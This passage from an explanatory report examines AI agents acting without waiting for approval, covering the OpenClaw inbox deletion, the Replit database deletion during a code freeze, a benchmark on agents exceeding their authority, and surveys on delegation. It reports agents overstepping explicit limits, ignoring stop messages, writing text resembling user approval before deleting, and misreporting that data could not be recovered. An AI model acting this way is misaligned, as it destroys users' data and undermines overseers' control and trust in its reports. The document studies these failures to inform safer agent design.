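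Mitchell and colleagues distinguish agents from search engines in reply to the objection that people will adapt to both in the same way. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. In reply to a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they agree that both are necessary but argue that explanations can mislead and that no interface can help a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks the expertise. The experiments on written reasons support the claim that explanations can mislead.

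The two positions differ most over what happens after the agent finishes. Anthropic's customers let agents work for hours, sometimes overnight, and then review the pull requests. They avoid hundreds of prompts but must judge a large piece of work they did not watch. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it was correct. The finished code may also contain no trace of what the agent did while working, such as opening a file of passwords. Developers who review only the result therefore rely on the automated check to have blocked such actions and on the agent to have waited where it was told to, which agents have not always done.

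## Incidents and tests in which agents acted without waiting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her decision. The agent began deleting emails before she had a chance to refuse. In most of the failures described so far, by contrast, a person saw a bad proposal and accepted it.

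### The deleted inbox

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat. It had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, according to Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue then used it on her real inbox. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction on his blog: "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

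Yue's screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. One of its commands included a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* mentions readers who pointed out that OpenClaw treats a message containing only "stop" as a fixed command. If they are right, Yue's messages probably failed because each contained other words, so the software passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. A stop button would have been safer, because people in a hurry don't remember exact wording.

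It is unclear how much mail she lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the command in the screenshot excluded recent messages and the keep list, and email in a trash folder can often be recovered.

Yue blamed *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a long session, the user's instructions and everything the agent has read, including hundreds of emails, fill this window. When it is nearly full, the software has a model summarise the session and continues from the summary. Yue's test inbox was too small to trigger this, but her real inbox was large enough. She concluded that the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

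The agent's later reply to Yue is only weak evidence against this explanation. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it", according to *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026). But her question had just repeated the instruction, and language models readily produce an apology that matches an accusation.

### Testing the explanation

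Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the case in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using a mailbox of 460 emails and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agent could delete emails but had been told to wait for instructions before acting. After compaction, a scripted user wrote only "Continue" or something similar.

| Stage | Sessions with a deletion nobody approved |
|---|---|
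| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the other 75. The sessions branched from only 20 summaries, so these figures are less certain than they look, but they support Yue's explanation.

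Forgetting the instruction is only part of the problem. In one session with the repeated instruction, the agent wrote text resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time.

Estimates of how often summaries lose such instructions vary with what researchers count. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long transcripts and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that 81% of users' requirements survived in 44 real coding sessions, but many of those requirements described the product itself, which a summary of the task would almost have to mention. Instructions like Yue's, about how the agent should work, were lost 36% of the time. This result is probably a better guide to everyday coding than Wang's, although it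 comes from only 39 instructions.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), a Register article in the AI Incident Database. He had also declared a freeze on all changes. The agent deleted his live database anyway, Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

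SFist (2025) reports that the agent said it had "panicked" and admitted ignoring an order to show all changes before making them. This explanation is no more reliable than the OpenClaw agent's apology, and the cause remains unclear. Lemkin had less reason than Yue to trust an instruction, though. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which he described returning to Replit eagerly "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes".

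The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that the company did recover the data. The agent was therefore too pessimistic about whether the data could be recovered, which it should have been able to check. An agent that wrongly said a deletion could be undone could persuade someone to approve a permanent loss.

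Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The company apologised and separated development databases from live ones, which changed what the agent could reach.

### How often agents exceed their authority

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University published a larger test. Their paper, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, defines an agent's authority separately for each task in an "authorization contract", which contains the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the job, and a list of actions outside the assignment. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any listed action, whether or not harm follows. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. An agent that posts a question there from the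 user's account has exceeded its authority, even if it then finds the right fix.

The researchers started from 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. They ran every task with four models (GLM 5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5), at two levels of reasoning effort and in three *harnesses* (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Every task had a permitted way to finish, but no technical control blocked the forbidden way. The agent could also ask a simulated user, who refused any proposal to exceed the assignment.

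| Condition | Runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Best combination (GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 10.5% |
| Worst combination (GLM 5.3, high effort, OpenAI's harness) | 26.6% |
| Low effort / high effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Ordinary pressure / malicious instructions | 23.5% / 17.6% |
| Forbidden action harmful / harmless | 17.9% / 20.8% |
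| Agent asked the user before finishing / did not ask | 14.0% / 21.6% |

Ordinary pressure includes vague requests and permitted routes that take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Such pressure led agents to exceed their authority more often than malicious text planted in the task did (*p* = 0.002). The difference between harmful and harmless actions could be due to chance. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.1% of the runs in which they finished the task, so a user who checks only the result would miss many of these cases.

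Agents that asked first did better, but Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that asking was the cause. The simulated user never approved a forbidden action, so in the remaining 14% of runs the agent must have asked about something else, acted before asking or disregarded the answer.

The 19.2% rate comes from tasks whose materials contained no text revealing the forbidden action, so the agent had to infer the limit from the assignment. Yue and Lemkin had stated their limits outright. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents interpret an assignment than of how they treat a direct prohibition, such as an order to wait.

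### An instruction to wait and an enforced limit

OpenClaw's security documentation describes rules in a model's prompt as "soft guidance only" and leaves hard enforcement to the software around the model. An instruction to propose and wait protects the user only if

1. the instruction is still in the context window when the agent reaches the action;
2. the model recognises that the instruction covers the action;
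3. the model obeys.

Compaction breaks the first condition. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested the second. The third can also fail, as it did in the 13 sessions in which an agent deleted emails despite a repeated instruction.

Storing the instruction outside the conversation helps with the first condition. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent reloads a project's main instruction file after compaction, but reloads rules in subfolders only when it next opens a matching file. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect the user's standing instructions in a separate list and add them to every summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, and the main model followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. This is a large improvement for very little computing time, but a failure rate of 4% to 7% is still high for permanent deletions.

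An enforced limit takes away the means to act. For Yue's inbox, it could work like this:

1. The agent receives a login that can read and search mail but can't delete it.
2. It produces an option set listing the messages it would delete, with a rationale for each group.
3. Yue ticks the ones she agrees with.
4. A separate program, which holds the only login that can delete, removes exactly those messages.

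If compaction erased the instruction during the second step, the agent might try to delete something, but the attempt would fail. The worst it could do is give her a bad list. For Lemkin's app, the agent would work on a copy of the database, and he would decide which changes to apply to the live one.

In the earlier formula, a person stops a share *s* of harmful proposals. If the agent acts without asking in a share *u* of harmful cases, the person can stop only *s*(1 − *u*) of them. For example, someone who catches 60% of harmful proposals stops 48% of all harmful cases if the agent does not ask in 20% of them. An enforced limit reduces *u* to zero for the actions it covers but does not change *s*, so approval fatigue remains a problem.

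The limit also has to cover every route to the action. Yue's agent ran terminal commands, and those in her screenshot searched her mail with a program called gog. An owner who lets such a program run without approval, to avoid a prompt for every search, may also be letting it delete mail. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a narrower rule that allows a program only with particular arguments. OpenClaw also ties each approval to the exact command and blocks a script that has changed since the owner approved it.

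### What the enforced limit costs

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's computer without asking, which its documentation describes as a deliberate choice for convenience. An owner can turn approvals on, but if nobody answers a request, OpenClaw blocks the command unless the owner has chosen otherwise. An agent that needs approval for deletions may therefore run overnight and have deleted nothing by morning.

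The time an owner spends approving an agent's actions depends heavily on how the software presents them. If an agent proposes deleting 300 emails, separate permission prompts at five seconds each would take the owner 25 minutes. A list that groups the emails under 15 senders, at ten seconds per group, would take two and a half minutes. Both designs enforce the limit equally well, but the list also shows the owner the whole proposal at once.

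Designers can also reserve the limit for actions that nobody can undo. An agent could move email to a recoverable folder without asking but be unable to empty that folder. The owner then doesn't have to wait, and can fix a mistake by moving the messages back after noticing it. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant whom Goldman interviewed, recommends a similar division in which people delegate some tasks fully, review others quickly and keep the rest for themselves. Automated checks, such as auto mode in Claude Code, are another compromise, since they rarely make the user wait but sometimes let a dangerous action through.

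In a survey reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, only 34.2% of companies verified an agent's authority at the moment it acted. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access.

### What this means for ordinary use

The two incidents show that agents with access to real data can act against an explicit instruction, but not how often this happens, because nobody counts the sessions in which an agent waited as told. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post drew almost 10 million views. Her job was surely part of the reason. Anthropic keeps an internal log of less famous cases in which agents took unwanted initiative. One agent deleted branches of a shared code project after misreading an instruction, and another attempted changes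 to a live database.

Zhang and colleagues counted the benchmark's runs, but they built every task around a situation that tempts agents to overstep. If one ordinary job in 20 contained such a situation, and agents never overstepped in the other jobs, the overall rate would be about 1% instead of 19.2%. Other features of the test lower the estimate. Runs lasted at most five minutes, so the test misses failures that build up over hours, and the researchers counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance.

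Surveys of companies produce higher numbers because they count organisations instead of runs. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, only 8% of organisations said their agents never exceed their permissions. If a company's agents overstep in an average of one in 10,000 runs, it has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case over 10,000 runs. The 65% in Infosecurity Magazine's headline is therefore compatible with a per-run rate far below the benchmark's.

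Agent developers could measure directly how often agents act without waiting, by finding sessions in which the user asked the agent to wait and counting how often it acted first. Anthropic's review of harmful Claude Code sessions comes closest to this, but it covered only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged.

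## Surveys and choice experiments on what people want

Summer Yue told her agent to suggest deletions and then wait, and most people ask for something similar in surveys. In *Human-AI Agent Interaction in a Business Context*, Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026) found that 21 of the 22 business users they surveyed (95%) wanted a human to confirm an agent's critical decisions. The researchers work at SAP, a business software company, and the users were developers, data scientists and similar professionals at a workshop on AI agents.

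The same share backed two other features: an agent that knows the user's role and permissions, and the ability to add or remove specialised agents. People can easily agree with every item on such a list, but when they had to rank broader principles, 65% put human control in their top three and only 15% chose the principle that includes adding and removing agents. In interviews, professionals said that by control they meant final approval at important points and a way to stop the agent, not a say in every step.

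### How a choice experiment separates features

A choice experiment makes people trade one feature against another. Paimann and colleagues designed 12 versions of a screen on which an agent helps a logistics employee load trucks, combining three features in every possible way. They asked 107 people who already used AI at work to choose between two versions at a time and collected 1,139 choices.

To see how this isolates the effect of one feature, suppose that only two features vary and that people pick each version this often when it appears (the numbers are invented):

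| | No pause button | Pause button |
|---|---|---|
| Loading indicator only | 28% | 36% |
| Agent's reasoning shown | 66% | 70% |

Showing the reasoning adds 38 percentage points without a pause button and 34 with one, an average of 36. The pause button adds 8 points without the reasoning and 4 with it, an average of 6. Because the features are combined at random, the pause button appears equally often on screens with and without reasoning, so it can't account for the 36 points. Researchers who compared only the screen with both features to the screen with neither would see a 42-point gap and couldn't tell which feature caused it.

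These are the actual estimates:

| Feature | Basic version | Full version | Change in the chance of being picked, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Loading indicator | Status, next steps, data sources and reasoning | +37.8 (31.9 to 41.9) |
| Accountability | Standard disclaimer | Disclaimer plus a warning on low-confidence recommendations | +22.5 (15.9 to 28.2) |
| Pause button | Absent | Present | +5.1 (0.0 to 10.1) |

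Transparency had the strongest effect, but going from a bare loading indicator to full reasoning is also a bigger change than adding one button. The effect of the pause button could be due to chance (*p* = 0.0502), and respondents may not have understood what it did. They also had little reason to value a pause button when looking at a picture of an agent that was working properly, whereas Yue badly needed one. The experiment didn't vary whether the user had to confirm a decision, so it can't show whether people would give up the approval that 95% had asked for in return for more transparency.

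### Which tasks people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life and work, from packing lists and job applications to medication and emotional support. Each person judged one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 judgements. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), if the AI were able to do all of it.

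| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Most people wanted to divide the work with the AI. When those who wanted at least some automation described how the AI should do the task, they asked for help or collaboration in about 66% of their answers, for the AI to carry out the task itself in 48%, and for both in 26%. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy.

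People explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8% of the answers. This is far below the 95% among business users, but those users were responding to a ready-made statement about critical decisions, while these people were writing freely about tasks that included finding recipes. Many may have assumed that they would make the final decision anyway.

Trust was the strongest predictor of delegation. With other factors held constant, people who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling, a concern that a more accurate agent would not remove.

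The evidence on perceived risk is less clear. With trust and other factors held constant, people who thought a task mattered more for their own or others' well-being did not want less automation, and neither did people with greater privacy concerns. But if risk makes people trust the AI less, holding trust constant hides part of the effect of risk. People who wanted little or no automation could select serious mistakes or a need for human judgement as reasons, but the paper doesn't report how many did. There is indirect evidence that human judgement matters, since trust in AI was lowest for mental health, and people wanted collaboration in 92% of answers about support in emotional distress. In 77% of answers about scheduling appointments, they wanted the AI to do the task itself.

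Even people who highly trust an AI often want to check its work. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, showed 56 people, mostly computer science students, an AI's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, participants said how they would handle a similar task. They chose to use the AI and check its output in 59% of cases, to reject its help in 29%, and to delegate fully in 12%. They still chose to check the output in 37 of the 64 cases where they gave the highest trust rating. Participants also became more willing to delegate over the seven tasks, even at the same level of trust, so early preferences may not last.

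### When values matter more than accuracy

Whether someone should want resuscitation near the end of life depends on their values, so an agent can't be right or wrong about it in the way it can about a flight time. In advance care planning, people state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train an agent to make such decisions for them. Participants entered what they valued in daily life, their goals for care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable illness to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each one, they decided whether they would want resuscitation and then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons.

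Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (87%). In 9 of these, they had first chosen the opposite, so the agent matched their original choice in only 56 decisions (75%). Participants switched to the agent's choice in 9 of the 19 decisions where it disagreed with their original one. Researchers could check whether such changes improved a diagnosis, but here the agent may have either helped people work out what they wanted or talked them into something else. Neth raised the same problem for the off-switch game.

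Several participants valued the help. One said the agent gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling", and another felt it was training her to plan properly. A third found it too agreeable and wanted it to challenge him. One mother chose resuscitation in most scenarios, although she knew it often fails, because she wanted her children to feel they had tried. An agent that considered only her chances of survival would have missed this reason.

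Some participants would let the agent speak for them. One preferred it to a doctor, and said it could be better than relatives who want the patient to live no matter what. Another recalled panicking and telling the doctor the opposite of what his dying mother wanted. Others would let the agent represent them only with a human witness or a human's final approval. One of them said her confidence would depend on how recently and how thoroughly she had tested it.

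Sim and colleagues cite research in which human proxies misjudged patients' wishes about a third of the time. The agent's lower error rate of 25% may partly reflect that participants had told it their preferences only minutes earlier, whereas relatives often have to decide years after the last conversation.

### Ratings after using an agent

People's preferences may change once an agent has acted for them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw for five tasks and rate each one from 1 to 5. In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without showing a preview. The students rated their wish for the agent to ask first at an average of 4.65 for this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others. All 20 mentioned the missing confirmation, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

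Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for this reaction, in which the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without permission. One student felt this way despite having told the agent to send the email once it was written, so users' instructions don't always predict whether they will later wish they had approved the action first. The researchers suggest that the desire to approve an action depends more on whether it is irreversible and visible to others than on how high the stakes are. But in their high-stakes task, the agent only identified which assignment file to submit and left the submission to the student, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of high stakes from that of irreversibility and visibility. No group used a version with a preview, so the study can't show how much one would have helped.

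*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared different degrees of involvement by randomly assigning 248 people to four versions of an agent for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Some could edit the plan before the agent started, some supervised each step, some did both and some did neither. The table shows the share of tasks with a correct result.

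| | Agent carries out the plan alone | Person supervises each step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan stands | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Involvement made the work more demanding, and planning with the agent also made it more frustrating. It did not change how much people trusted the agent or help them tell good plans from bad ones. The effect on results depended on the task. When the agent's plan for setting an alarm was already correct, letting people edit it lowered success from 95% to 75% if the agent then worked alone. When the agent tended to choose the wrong trip itinerary, supervision raised success from 6% to 23%. The agent used GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, so these success rates are a poor guide to current agents. However, the harm from editing a good plan resembles what happened to g-AMIE's diagnoses.

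Users of a more recent system liked planning with the agent. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft agent that browses the web, lets the user edit its plan, and asks for approval before risky actions. Twelve people tried it for an hour and gave it a usability score of 74.6 out of 100, but only 42% said they would like to use it often. They often edited plans to add their own preferences. Several wanted to approve payments or emails but saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

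### Why liking a design is weak evidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for what appear to be the same sessions. Of 31 completed attempts at three set tasks, 16 ended with a wrong result, including 10 of 12 at the hardest task, which was to compare the prices of aquarium tickets and annual passes. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it". Users can therefore give a clear screen a good usability score even when the results are poor, because they can't account for errors they missed.

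The researchers then built a new review screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. These findings are a reason for caution about the transparency that business users strongly preferred.

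People sometimes prefer the design that helps them perform best. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three earlier designs, people found the most errors with the one they liked best. But the designs that made people think before seeing an AI's advice were less popular, even though they reduced over-reliance. Reviewers in the g-AMIE trial also mostly rated their experience positively, although independent doctors often found the reviewers' decisions inadequate.

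What people say they want can also differ from what they do. Nearly all the business users wanted to confirm critical decisions, while a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. These findings don't contradict each other, because they come from different people, and someone may want to approve a payment but not a routine command. Still, people answering a hypothetical question don't have to pay what they offer. One person in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues offered $200,000 to have a single task automated, while the median offer was $10. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording what people actually hand over, whether they check the result, and when they take back control, but they have not yet tested this method.

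Satisfaction still matters for safety, because people can switch off a safeguard they dislike. Suppose a strict review screen helps people stop 60% of harmful proposals, but half of users turn it off and then stop none. Overall, users stop 30%. If a more pleasant screen helps people stop only 40%, but just one in ten turns it off, users stop 36%. To choose between the screens, a designer needs to know what share of harmful proposals people stop with each one and how many people still use it after the first week.
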